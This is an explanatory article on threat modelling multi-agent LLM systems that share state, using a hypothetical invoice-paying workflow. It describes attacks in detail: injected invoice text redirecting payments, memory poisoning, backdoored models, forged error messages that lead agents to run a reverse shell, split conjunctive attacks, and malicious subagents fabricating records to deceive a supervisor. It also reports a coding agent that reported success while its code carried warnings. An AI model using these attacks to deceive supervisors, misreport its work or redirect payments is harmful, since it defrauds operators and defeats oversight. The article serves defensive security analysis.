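# Threat modelling for multi-agent LLM systems that share state

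## What is a shared-state multi-agent system, and how can one of its agents be compromised?

A shared-state multi-agent system is software in which several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work on one task and keep their results in a common record. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic told a conference workshop that agents are "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). In this loop, ordinary code sends the model its instructions and the material for the task. The model replies with an answer or with a request to use a tool, such as a web search. If the model requests a tool, the code runs it, adds the result to the material and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer.

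NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools. The definition also covers systems with several sub-agents and additional software to orchestrate them. This additional software, the orchestration layer, runs the agents, merges what they write and determines which one acts next.

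Developers commonly draw such a system as a graph. Each agent is a node, and each hand-off of work from one agent to another is an edge. The shared state is the record that the nodes have in common. It consists of named entries, called fields, such as an amount or an approval.

### An invoice workflow

A hypothetical company uses five agents to pay its suppliers. The Reader extracts payment details from suppliers' emails. The Researcher looks up the supplier on the web, the Reviewer approves or refuses the invoice, and the Payer sends the money. The Coordinator assigns the work.

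| Agent | Reads | Writes | May do outside the shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | supplier emails, `next_step` | `supplier_id`, `bank_account`, `amount` | open supplier emails |
| Researcher | `supplier_id`, `next_step`, web pages | `supplier_notes` | search the web |
| Reviewer | `supplier_id`, `bank_account`, `amount`, `supplier_notes`, `next_step` | `approval` | nothing |
| Payer | `amount`, `bank_account`, `approval`, `next_step` | `payment_record` | send money |
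| Coordinator | every field | `next_step` | nothing |

The last column lists permissions, the actions the system lets each agent take. Only the Payer can send money, and only the Reader and the Researcher take in text from outside the company. The Coordinator has no outside permissions, but every other agent reads what it writes. Because it is an agent rather than code, text can also influence what it does.

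### One step of the workflow

The mechanics are easy to see in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, because its maker, LangChain, documents each part separately. Suppose an invoice for 4,200 euros has arrived and `next_step` assigns it to the Reader.

The orchestration layer first gives the Reader the current state. The Reader opens the email, calls its model and returns a partial update, which contains only the fields to be changed, in this case a supplier number, a bank account and the amount 4,200. The orchestration layer merges this update into the record. For each field, a small function, which LangChain calls a reducer, computes the result from the old and new values. By default, the new value replaces the old one. A developer can choose another rule for a field, such as appending new entries to a list. The accepted change from the old version of the record to the new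 one is called a transition.

The orchestration layer then saves a checkpoint, a copy of the state from which the run can resume, and picks the next node using either a fixed edge or a routing function, which can read the state before it returns a node's name. In the invoice workflow, the Coordinator runs after each of the other agents, reads the whole record and updates `next_step`. A routing function then reads that field and starts the agent named in it.

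The default merge works the same way regardless of which agent is writing. LangChain's documentation states that a node can write to any field in the graph's state, including fields outside the input that the developer declared for it. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reports that CrewAI and AutoGen also do not assign agents ownership of what they write. The paper is concerned with accidental overwrites. When four agents wrote to one field at the same time and the last write won, they silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials. An attacker can exploit the same lack of ownership. The "Writes" column in the table above lists what each agent is meant to write, but the code around each model determines whether the agent is held to that list. The Reader's model cannot write to `approval` if the code copies three values from its answer into three fixed fields, but it can if the code passes on whatever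 fields the model produced.

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each super-step, a single tick in which every scheduled node runs, possibly in parallel. In a worked example from LangChain, a run with two agents in sequence leaves four checkpoints: one empty, one with the user's input, and one after each agent. If the system crashes, an operator can restart it from the last checkpoint. An operator can also replay a run from an earlier checkpoint, but every later node then executes again, including its model calls and requests to outside services. The Payer could then pay twice, unless the payment service detects the repeated request and rejects it.

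Operators can also edit the state by hand. An edit creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged, and the operator can choose which node to attribute it to. This helps operators steer a stalled run, but it also means that a node's name on a change is weak evidence that the node made it.

### Three forms of shared state

The record in the invoice workflow is a typed workflow state, meaning that a schema declares its fields in advance and often the type of value each may hold. Microsoft's Agent Framework has a looser version, in which a workflow's components store and fetch shared data by key. Microsoft warns against reusing a workflow instance for several tasks, because each agent's conversation persists between runs and material from one task can appear in the next.

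In a group chat, the shared state is the conversation, and every agent sees its full history. Microsoft describes an orchestrator that, after each turn, broadcasts the new message to all the other agents and then selects the next speaker. The selector can be a plain function or an agent with its own instructions. Messages in the conversation can persuade a selector agent to change its choice, but they can't affect a function that goes through the participants in a fixed order. A function whose choice depends on message content can still be manipulated. One of Microsoft's sample functions passes the turn to the writer when the researcher's last message contains the words "i have finished", so anyone who controls the researcher's text controls when that happens.

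Older sample code in Microsoft's *Group Chat* ends the conversation when a message's author is "Editor" and its text contains "APPROVE". Each agent's own code fills in the author's name, so an attacker who supplied one agent's code could sign its messages as "Editor". Even an honest editor would end the conversation by writing "I cannot APPROVE this". This is teaching code and shouldn't be held to the standard of a payment system, but it shows that a decision may depend on only a simple check of a message's author and text.

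The third form is a shared memory store, which outlives any single task. LangChain distinguishes it from a checkpoint, which belongs to one thread (a single continuing conversation or job). The store holds facts and preferences for use across threads. A company might use one to keep its notes on suppliers from one invoice to the next. Real systems mix the forms. The AG2 framework, for example, combines a group chat with a set of variables that every agent in the conversation can use.

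An agent's persistent state can include records that don't look like memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent state in agents, counts permissions, credentials, lists of open commitments and audit records, because any of these can authorise a later action. For example, an approval left over from last month can authorise an action today.

### Threat modelling

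Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how an attack on a particular design could succeed. The analyst lists the assets worth protecting, describes the attacker and their abilities, finds the entry points, traces the paths from the entry points to the assets, and then looks for controls that would block those paths. In the invoice workflow, the main asset is the company's money. The most likely attacker is someone who can send an email, and the email is the entry point. One path runs through the Reader and the `bank_account` field to the Payer. A control might be a rule that the Payer sends money only to accounts a person has confirmed.

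This differs from compiling a catalogue of threats. For *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) had a generative model propose threats against long technical descriptions of multi-agent systems, which produced about 1,700 candidates. Their published taxonomy has 193 items in nine categories. Such a list is a useful reminder of what to look for, but the invoice company cannot use it to determine which items matter in a system where one agent out of five can send money. That depends on which agents read what from which other agents.

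Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, derive their threats from a formal model instead. They assume that each user request has a minimal set of actions that would fulfil it, and they count any action outside that set as privilege escalation. The set covers tool calls and messages between agents, including their arguments, so a payment of the right amount to the wrong account is an escalation even though the Payer is allowed to make payments. A defender cannot simply check each action against the minimal set because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, it is usually not known in advance.

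They then go through every kind of action in the model and ask how an attacker could abuse it. They find five routes: the user's request, the result of a tool, text retrieved from a database, a message from one agent to another, and a tool call by an untrustworthy third-party agent. The model has no action for writing to a shared record, so an analyst of a shared-state system has to add one. In the invoice workflow, for example, the Reader can supply the account number that the Payer uses without ever sending the Payer a message.

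Most of these routes rely on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text is in material the agent fetches, such as a web page or an email. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the lost boundary between code and data. Conventional software defends against injected commands by keeping the two strictly apart, but a language model receives both as text and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's. An attack can therefore work without a software flaw. For example, an invoice could contain a line in white type stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the accounts department has already confirmed the new account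 number.

Training a model to resist injected instructions does not fully protect an agent. Ji and colleagues attacked a smart-home agent protected by SecAlign, a fine-tuning method designed for this purpose. They paired an owner's harmless request to hear guests' messages with a guest's demand to open the front door, and found that the attack remained practical.

A confused deputy is a component that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The idea is much older than language models. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an Android app without permission to see the user's location obtains it through the system's settings app, which has that permission. Li and colleagues explain that a low-privilege agent can similarly induce a more privileged one to carry out a sensitive operation, bypassing access controls that would have stopped the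 first agent from acting alone. They add that exchanging information through shared workspaces and memory makes "implicit delegation" more likely, where one agent triggers another's action with no clear chain of authorisation. In the invoice workflow, the Payer is the obvious deputy because it is authorised to send money and takes the account number from a field that another agent filled in.

### Routes to a compromised agent

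An agent is compromised if an attacker controls or steers its output by any means. The easiest is injected text, which only requires the attacker to send an email or publish a web page. It is also unreliable, because the model may ignore the injected instruction.

Memory poisoning exploits the same weakness. The attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into a store during one ordinary interaction, and an agent retrieves it later. Ding and colleagues point out that retrieval can happen long after the attacker's session has ended, when filtering the current prompt no longer helps because the poisoned content is already in the store.

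A malicious tool can return false results or hidden instructions each time an agent calls it. Ji and colleagues exclude this threat by assuming that tools come from a trusted supplier, whereas Li and colleagues list the providers of tools, reusable skills, memory services and models among the possible adversaries. The wider list seems safer for any system that installs components from unknown suppliers. A malicious tool may also compromise more than one agent. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Li and colleagues use as their example, plugins run inside the central gateway process and inherit its privileges, so a hostile plugin would control the process that routes work to every agent.

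Finally, an attacker may replace the model or supply one with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates. The attacker then does not have to get a sound model to follow malicious instructions. NIST lists both backdoored models and poisoned training data as risks of agent systems. If all five agents in the invoice workflow called the same model service, this attack could compromise them all at once. That is a reason to record in the threat model which agents share a supplier.

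Because an agent can be compromised in many ways, and the easiest can't be reliably blocked, it makes sense to begin the analysis with one agent already compromised. The analyst assumes that the attacker controls everything this agent writes, can use all its permissions, and knows the system's design, but that the orchestration layer and the other agents' models and instructions are intact. This gives the attacker more control than most real injections do, but less than a hostile plugin in the gateway, which needs a separate analysis. The assumption also covers an agent that fails without an attacker, since a wrong account number does the same damage whether somebody planted it or the Reader misread the invoice. An attacker who compromises the Reader gains its access to a mailbox and three fields, but no permission to send money.

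## Why is it not enough to examine each agent on its own?

The simplest security review examines one agent at a time, listing what it is allowed to do and checking whether it could do anything else. The invoice workflow can pass this review and still send the company's money to a thief.

Suppose the company owes a real supplier 4,200 euros. An attacker who knows this emails an invoice in the supplier's name that lists the attacker's bank account. The Reader copies the details into the shared state, as intended. The Researcher confirms that the supplier exists and writes an accurate note. The Reviewer sees a known supplier and a plausible amount, so it approves. The Payer then sends 4,200 euros to the account in `bank_account`. No agent exceeded its permissions, and none could have caused the theft alone.

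*Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider's talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, describes the same pattern in an illustrative customer-service system with four agents. A support ticket carries a hidden instruction. The triage agent, which talks to customers, passes it along as context, the transaction agent changes an account, and the supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. The talk opens with a real case from 2025, in which researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data from a user's mail, even though the email intake, the search, the model call and the connectors all worked within their access rules. Copilot was one assistant with several components, so the case is only an analogy for a multi-agent system.

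### What the argument assumes

The argument against per-agent review depends on four premises, and a particular design may not satisfy all of them:

- An attacker can influence what at least one agent writes. This is false of a system that reads only material the company's own staff produced, provided the staff are honest and careful.
- That agent's writing reaches an agent with a permission the first one lacks. If no influence path connects the two, the damage stays within the first agent's own permissions.
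- The receiving agent acts on what it reads without checking it against a source the attacker can't touch. A Payer that looks up every account in a list confirmed by a person would have stopped the theft.
- The reviewer of each agent asks whether its actions are permitted, and takes its inputs as given.

The third premise usually holds. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that most frameworks let agents act on the messages they receive without verifying them.

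Reviewing the Payer on its own cannot distinguish a dangerous design from a safe one, even if the reviewer assumes that every field it reads is hostile. The reviewer would correctly find that the Payer will pay anyone, but would reach the same verdict whether the account numbers come from strangers' emails or from the finance director. To tell these designs apart, the reviewer has to ask which agent writes `bank_account` and what that agent reads, which requires analysing the graph.

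Sometimes nobody can do that analysis in full. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, consider agents that belong to different organisations. Each organisation typically keeps its own logs and audit tools, so none can trace an event back through another's agents. Such an organisation can review only its own part of the graph, and should treat any input from outside it as attacker-controlled.

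### Hijacking the flow of control

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether such chains work against real software. They asked systems built with three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) to do ordinary tasks, such as showing the contents of a file or a web page. The file or page contained the attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

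The attack imitates an error message. In the simplest version, a coordinating agent asks a file-reading agent to open a file. The file contains text stating that access is denied and that the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program. The file-reading agent reports this. The coordinating agent believes the report and tells a third agent, which can execute code, to run the file. This third agent is the confused deputy. The program it runs is a reverse shell, which connects to the attacker's computer and gives the attacker a command line on the user's machine.

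Triedman and colleagues distinguish data (the content that agents produce) from metadata (such as status reports and error messages). Their attack works through the metadata, which the system uses to decide what to do next. It exploits the same flexibility that lets these systems recover from real errors.

In the main experiment, a web page led the agents to download and run the malicious file. The experiment covered five set-ups (three ways of organising AutoGen, plus the other two frameworks), with reported average success rates from 45% to 64%. For four of the five, a plain mean of the figures for each model would be somewhat higher. Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's code every time in one AutoGen set-up, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so 2% of the time in MetaGPT. That AutoGen set-up had no coordinating agent, and its agents took turns in a fixed order.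 Replacing a coordinator with ordinary code is therefore no defence if the agents still read and trust one another's reports.

Direct requests are the most useful comparison for judging per-agent review. When a user openly asked them to run malicious code, systems using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never complied. With the forged error message, systems using the same model ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the set-up. A reviewer who tested GPT-4o by asking it to do something harmful would have passed it. So would a reviewer who tested only known injections, since three older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time.

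Triedman and colleagues describe some runs in which an agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings into the code but reported success to the coordinating agent, which ordered it to run the program. One agent's refusal did not stop the others, and the coordinating agent missed the warnings because it read only the status report. The paper presents these as individual cases and does not give a rate.

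This early result dates from March 2025, and its success rates were measured on models released in 2024. Four months later, Trail of Bits published working demonstrations of the same kind of attack in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025). Using models from 2026, Zhang, Dong and colleagues found in *The Show-Up Attack* (2026) that a supervising agent will still accept forged records from a malicious subagent, although the consequence they measured was milder than running hostile code.

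### Is interaction the cause?

A failure in a multi-agent system may not result from interaction between the agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of these systems and found that researchers can easily blame interaction for a failure just because it occurred in a multi-agent system. They propose a counterfactual test that repeats the attack without the interaction. If the failure stays much the same, the system inherited it from a single agent. If it becomes rarer or less severe, interaction was amplifying it. If it disappears, interaction created it. The test doesn't suit failures such as collusion, which are defined by a relation between agents and have no single-agent version.

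By this standard, Triedman and colleagues' experiment lacks a baseline in which one agent with both web access and permission to run code receives the same malicious page. Such an agent might have run the file too. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can cross from one agent to another, but not how much harder the attack would have been with only one agent.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, though for another kind of attack. They gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to 12 multi-agent arrangements of the same model. The requests came from three existing benchmarks: 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 in code generation and 44 on a computer desktop. Each run ended in one of four ways: the system refused while planning, refused after handing out the work, took some harmful action without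 finishing, or completed the harmful task.

The arrangements differ in how they divide the work. A coordinating agent can give one executor a whole plan, or give it one action at a time and check each result before choosing the next, which the paper calls stepwise execution. It can also divide the work among specialists, such as one agent that only clicks and another that only fills in forms. In a chain, the specialists work in a fixed order without a coordinator, while in a mesh they delegate freely to one another. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

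| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator, one executor, broad plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Coordinator, one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator, one executor, stepwise | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Coordinator, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator, three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Coordinator, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
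| Coordinator, four specialists, shared memory | 33.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |
| Mesh of four specialists, shared memory | 8.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

On browser tasks, a single agent completed 10% of harmful requests, while systems with a coordinator and two to four specialists completed 27% to 38%. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% to between 40% and 45%. The multi-agent systems also did slightly better on harmless tasks, so a company that tested only for performance would have chosen the more dangerous design. Hagag and colleagues attribute the greater compliance with harmful requests to fragmentation. The coordinator breaks the request into small steps without judging the whole, and each specialist sees an instruction to click a button or type some text, which gives it little reason to refuse.

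Stepwise execution reduced the browser figure to 3%. The difference from the single agent is seven tasks and could be partly chance, but the result is consistent with the 5% for the other two single-executor designs. On code, stepwise execution instead raised completion from 9.4% to 25%. The chain had the highest completion rate on code, 42.5%, even though its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in that order. Including a reviewer evidently didn't ensure that any agent checked whether the program should be written at all. Hagag and colleagues suggest that later agents received the harmful request as an ordinary specification.

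These results support the claim that a single agent's tendency to refuse is a poor predictor of the system's. But adding agents doesn't always make matters worse. In five of the 12 multi-agent arrangements, GPT-4o completed fewer harmful browser tasks than it did alone. Yang and colleagues likewise caution that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, roles and protocols. Designers therefore can't assume that using fewer agents or adding a reviewer will make a system safer.

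### Private and shared memory

The comparison of private and shared memory does not settle whether shared state is dangerous. Agents either kept their own state or all saw the full history of actions, observations and reasoning. On browser tasks, the results differed by only one or two tasks out of 100. On the desktop, shared memory changed nothing under a coordinator and added two completed tasks out of 44 in the mesh. Only the code results changed by more than a handful of tasks, with completion rising from 17.5% to 23.8% under a coordinator but falling from 20.6% to 15% in the mesh.

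In tests of other models, with four specialists under a coordinator, sharing raised completion on browser tasks from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B and lowered it from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. Hagag and colleagues reasonably suggest that a shared history can help an agent notice a harmful pattern but can also help it finish a harmful job, and which effect is stronger depends on the model and the task.

The attacker in this study is a malicious user who openly asks for something harmful. In the invoice company, the equivalent would be an employee who instructs the workflow to commit fraud. Hagag and colleagues list compromised agents, injections in web pages and memory poisoning as outside their scope, so the shared memory in the experiment was a truthful record of what the agents had done. The small differences in the table are therefore not evidence that an attacker could do little damage by writing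 a false entry into such a record.

### Harm that needs two parts

In the cases so far, one agent's bad output was enough to cause harm. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a proof about harm that needs two contributions at once. Its model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules by which certain capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything obtainable from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

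Let *a* stand for the ability to put the attacker's account in the record, *p* for the ability to approve the invoice, and *f* for a payment to the attacker. The only rule is that *a* and *p* together produce *f*. Then:

cl({*a*}) = {*a*}

cl({*p*}) = {*p*}

cl({*a*, *p*}) = {*a*, *p*, *f*}

An agent with only *a* is safe, and so is an agent with only *p*, but the two agents together are unsafe. Combining safe agents can therefore produce an unsafe system.

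The example also shows a weakness of simple graphs. Suppose an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is sufficient for the second. Any path to *f* from *a* or *p* starts at just one of them, which would make that one sufficient on its own. The graph therefore cannot represent a harm that requires both, unless the analyst adds an artificial node meaning "*a* and *p*". An influence path means only that one agent can affect another, so it does connect the Reader to the Payer. But it doesn't show whether an attacker who controls the Reader also needs the Reviewer to approve.

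Spera acknowledges that the proof's mathematics is modest. Similar results have long existed in logic, and security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur. Spera does report that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool task records from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Because these were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, the figure indicates how common this structure is but does not measure how often it can be exploited.

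*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack split between a harmless-looking phrase in the user's request and a harmless-looking addition to the hidden instructions of one third-party agent. The system divides the request into pieces and sends each to an agent. If the piece containing the phrase reaches the altered agent, the phrase and the added instructions combine to make the agent misbehave. Someone who inspected only the request, or only the agent's instructions, would find little to object to.

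These attacks initially succeeded 23% to 33% of the time, averaged over three ways of connecting the agents. After the researchers optimised where to put each half and how strongly the phrase affected routing, the averages rose to between 60% and 65%. Filters that examine one message at a time were much worse at detecting the optimised attacks.

The experiment falls short of a working theft. The router was a formula that assigned probabilities, the main tests used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and an attack counted as successful when the compromised agent printed a reserved marker. The two halves of the attack weren't always harmless on their own. With Mistral-7B in a chain, the altered instructions alone triggered the marker in half of the trials. The result is best read as showing that an attacker can divide an attack so that inspecting the parts separately is unreliable. An analyst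 who begins with one compromised agent should therefore assume that the attacker can supply ordinary inputs elsewhere in the system at the same time.

### Would better models make graph analysis unnecessary?

These may well be problems of weak models. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks under any of the 13 configurations, whereas GPT-4o reached 38%. On code tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in most configurations and 1.2% in the worst. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 7% on browser tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that models with stronger safety training can detect a harmful purpose from a fragment of the task. If this ability continues to improve, dividing a harmful request among agents will no longer disguise it, and the company might do better to spend its money on a good model than on an analyst.

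The 3% understates how often GPT-5.4 took harmful actions. On desktop tasks it completed 11.4% of the harmful requests alone and 15.9% under simple delegation. That is a difference of only two tasks out of 44, but both rates are well above 3%. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4 took some harmful action without finishing in a further 25% of cases when a coordinating agent gave one executor a detailed plan, compared with 3% when it worked alone. These partial cases matter as much as the completed ones when the action is irreversible, such as a payment.

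The larger difficulty is that every request in the test was harmful on its face, so a model could succeed by recognising the harm and refusing. The Payer in the invoice workflow can't rely on this, because it reads an amount, an approval and a bank account number, and an attacker's account number looks like any other. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse requests for fraud doesn't help it identify which of two valid account numbers belongs to the supplier. For that, the Payer needs information from a source the attacker doesn't control.

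Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of this on recent models. Their system has a supervisor agent, which corresponds to the Coordinator, and nine subagents with separate jobs such as payments and messages. One malicious subagent tries to get included in tasks outside its job. The tasks are harmless, such as sending someone a greeting, so there is no harmful request to refuse. An attack succeeds if the malicious subagent receives the task or influences how the supervisor assigns it.

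All six models tested as supervisors were vulnerable. With the same attacking model, attacks that relied on the malicious agent's own messages succeeded against GPT-5.6-Sol in 73% of tasks and against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 32%. The highest success rate against GPT-5.6-Sol in any condition was 93%. Six models are too few to conclude that more capable supervisors are easier to deceive, but the results give no sign that capability solves the problem.

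Forged evidence made attacks on some supervisors much more successful. When Gemini-3.6-Flash played every role, attacks succeeded 16% of the time if the malicious agent merely claimed to have a wider job, and 99% of the time if it fabricated records of having done that job before. The model evidently gave little weight to unsupported claims, but it had no way to check records. Users would have noticed little, because the system still completed 97% of their tasks across the attacks that used only the malicious agent's messages. Zhang and colleagues also tried more reasoning effort, warnings in the prompt and limits on communication, but none of these protected the supervisors consistently.

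The benchmark doesn't measure damage, and an agent can be included in a task without doing any. In the invoice workflow, though, inclusion could easily lead to damage. A compromised Reader could invent some history to persuade the Coordinator that the company always returns approved invoices to the Reader for a final check. The Coordinator would set `next_step` accordingly, and the Reader, still writing only to its own fields, would replace the account number after the Reviewer had approved the old one.

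Better models help most against attacks that ask an agent for something recognisably wrong. An analyst can reasonably treat an agent with a strong model as harder to compromise by injection. But the evidence for this comes from particular models on particular tasks, so the company would need to gather it again whenever it changed a model. Changing the model also doesn't remove the path from strangers' emails to the Payer.

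## How do you draw a threat model of the whole graph?

The path from a stranger's email to the Payer is easy to spot in a workflow with five agents and seven fields, but in a larger system an analyst needs a procedure for finding such paths. In the one described here, the analyst makes a table of what each agent reads and writes, turns it into a graph, and uses the graph to work out which permissions an attacker could misuse after taking over one agent.

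### From a table to a graph

The analyst begins by listing the agents, the fields of the shared state, the tools, and the permissions that come with each tool. The next step is a table with one column per agent and one row per field, with R where the agent reads the field and W where it can write to it. Anything outside the record that an agent reads gets a row too. For the invoice workflow, the result is:

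| Field or source | Reader | Researcher | Reviewer | Payer | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `supplier_id` | W | R | R | | R |
| `bank_account` | W | | R | R | R |
| `amount` | W | | R | R | R |
| `supplier_notes` | | W | R | | R |
| `approval` | | | W | R | R |
| `payment_record` | | | | W | R |
| `next_step` | R | R | R | R | R, W |
| Supplier emails | R | | | | |
| Web pages | | R | | | |

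The Ws should show what the code lets each agent write, rather than what the design document specifies. The Rs should also reflect the code, because an agent that receives the whole record in its prompt reads every field, including those it doesn't need.

The analyst then draws an arrow from agent A to agent B wherever A can write a field that B reads, even if the two never exchange a message. The Reader never messages the Payer, but it writes `bank_account` and `amount`, so it gets an arrow to the Payer. The whole table produces 13 arrows, including four into the Coordinator and four out of it.

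The analyst next adds channels outside the record: shared files, memory stores, and any web page that one agent can edit and another reads. Suppose the company kept a payment history, which the Payer adds to after each payment and the Researcher reads when the same supplier sends another invoice. That would add an arrow from the Payer to the Researcher, even though a month might pass between the two. The analyst should also note which agents share a model, a prompt or a source of documents. These common causes aren't arrows, but they could make several agents fail at once. Yang and colleagues point out that they are hard to distinguish from deliberate coordination.

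Cycles should be marked separately on the graph. Every agent in a cycle can affect every other, so an attacker gains the same reach from any of them. For most purposes, the analyst can treat the cycle as one large agent with all its members' permissions.

An arrow means that one agent can influence another, which is different from authority to approve or carry out an action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) therefore uses separate graphs for who can send messages to whom, who can authorise a protected step such as a payment, and who can request that step. In the invoice workflow, the Reader can influence the payment, the Reviewer authorises it and the Payer makes it. A diagram that showed only authority would leave out the Reader, where the theft began.

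### Reach and effective permissions

After drawing the graph, the analyst assumes that an attacker controls one agent, finds everything that agent can affect, and repeats this for each agent. Schneider recommends writing down what each agent would try to achieve as an adversary, and considering both an agent that goes rogue and one that an outsider has hijacked. For example, a hijacked Coordinator might try to reroute approvals so that fraudulent payments look legitimate.

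Finding an agent's reach is mechanical. The analyst follows the arrows out of the agent, then the arrows out of each agent found that way, and stops when no new agent turns up. Formally, let R(*a*) be the fields and other channels that agent *a* reads, W(*a*) those it can write, and P(*a*) its own permissions. Then:

*a* → *b* if W(*a*) and R(*b*) have at least one member in common

reach(*a*) = all agents other than *a* at the end of some path of arrows from *a*

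E(*a*) = P(*a*) ∪ P(*b*₁) ∪ P(*b*₂) ∪ …, where *b*₁, *b*₂, … are the agents in reach(*a*)

The effective permissions of an agent *a*, written E(*a*), are its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach. In the original invoice workflow, all five agents, even the Coordinator, have the same effective permissions: to open supplier emails, search the web and send money.

Effective permissions are an upper bound on what an attacker can misuse, because influence may stop anywhere along a path. A field that holds only a number can carry a wrong amount but not an instruction. The receiving agent may ignore what it reads or check it against another source. Timing can also rule out a path. The Payer can reach the Reader through the Coordinator, but it writes `payment_record` only after the money has gone, so that write can't change the payment.

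*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), which defines a similar relation between agents, points out that successive arrows in a path may depend on different fields, so a path doesn't prove that any piece of data travels its whole length. For instance, the Researcher's path to the Payer runs through `supplier_notes` and then `approval`. None of the note's text reaches the Payer, but a misleading note could still lead the Reviewer to approve a bad invoice. The paper therefore treats the relation as a "conservative screening condition", a way to find combinations of agents that need a closer look.

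The absence of a path is stronger evidence than its presence. If the table is complete and no path leads from the Researcher to the mailbox, a hostile web page can't use the Researcher to reach the company's emails. If the analyst forgot a temporary file or an error log, the graph may lack an arrow and understate what an attacker can reach.

The bound also treats permissions one at a time, but some harms need two. Ji and colleagues describe two colluding Android apps, one that can read a user's Gmail credentials and one that has internet access. Together they can send the credentials to an attacker, which neither could do alone. The Reader and the Researcher could do something similar if the Reader copied a confidential line from the mailbox into `supplier_id` and the Researcher then opened a web address containing it. For each agent, the analyst should therefore ask what an attacker could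 do by combining several of its effective permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves a tighter limit for systems in which agents delegate work to sub-agents. Each resource has a number between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could cause. A sub-agent may use a resource only if the resource is within the sub-agent's assigned scope and the number fits within the sub-agent's remaining risk budget. The scope and the budget can only stay the same or shrink from parent to sub-agent, so a compromised sub-agent never has more to misuse than its parent had.

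This is a useful guarantee about the authority a sub-agent holds, but it doesn't limit what the sub-agent can affect through shared state. The Reader already has narrow authority, and the theft still works because the Payer acts as a confused deputy. So a system that delegates carefully still needs the read/write table.

### Replacing the Coordinator with code

In the original workflow, every agent writes something the Coordinator reads, and every agent reads the Coordinator's `next_step`. Each of the five agents therefore reaches the other four, which makes 20 ordered pairs. All five belong to one cycle, so the company can learn little from the graph about which agent to worry about.

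Suppose the company replaces the Coordinator with fixed code that runs the Reader, the Researcher, the Reviewer and the Payer in that order. The code starts each agent once the previous one has filled in its fields, and starts the Payer only if `approval` is "yes". It never interprets free text, and `next_step` disappears. Five arrows remain, from the Reader to each of the other three agents, from the Researcher to the Reviewer, and from the Reviewer to the Payer.

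| Agent | Reaches | Number reached | Effective permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Researcher, Reviewer, Payer | 3 | open supplier emails, search the web, send money |
| Researcher | Reviewer, Payer | 2 | search the web, send money |
| Reviewer | Payer | 1 | send money |
| Payer | none | 0 | send money |

That leaves 6 reachable pairs instead of 20. Whoever writes a field that a routing rule reads can also affect which agent runs next, so an analyst should draw an arrow from that writer to any agent the rule can start. In this design, the graph already contains those arrows. The count of 6 holds only if the code enforces the table. If every agent received the whole record and could write to any field, all 12 ordered pairs among the four agents would be reachable.

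The redesign blocks some attacks. A hostile web page can no longer use the Researcher to make the Coordinator send the Reader back to the mailbox. A compromised Reader also can't get an approved invoice sent back to it, because the code runs the Reader only once per invoice.

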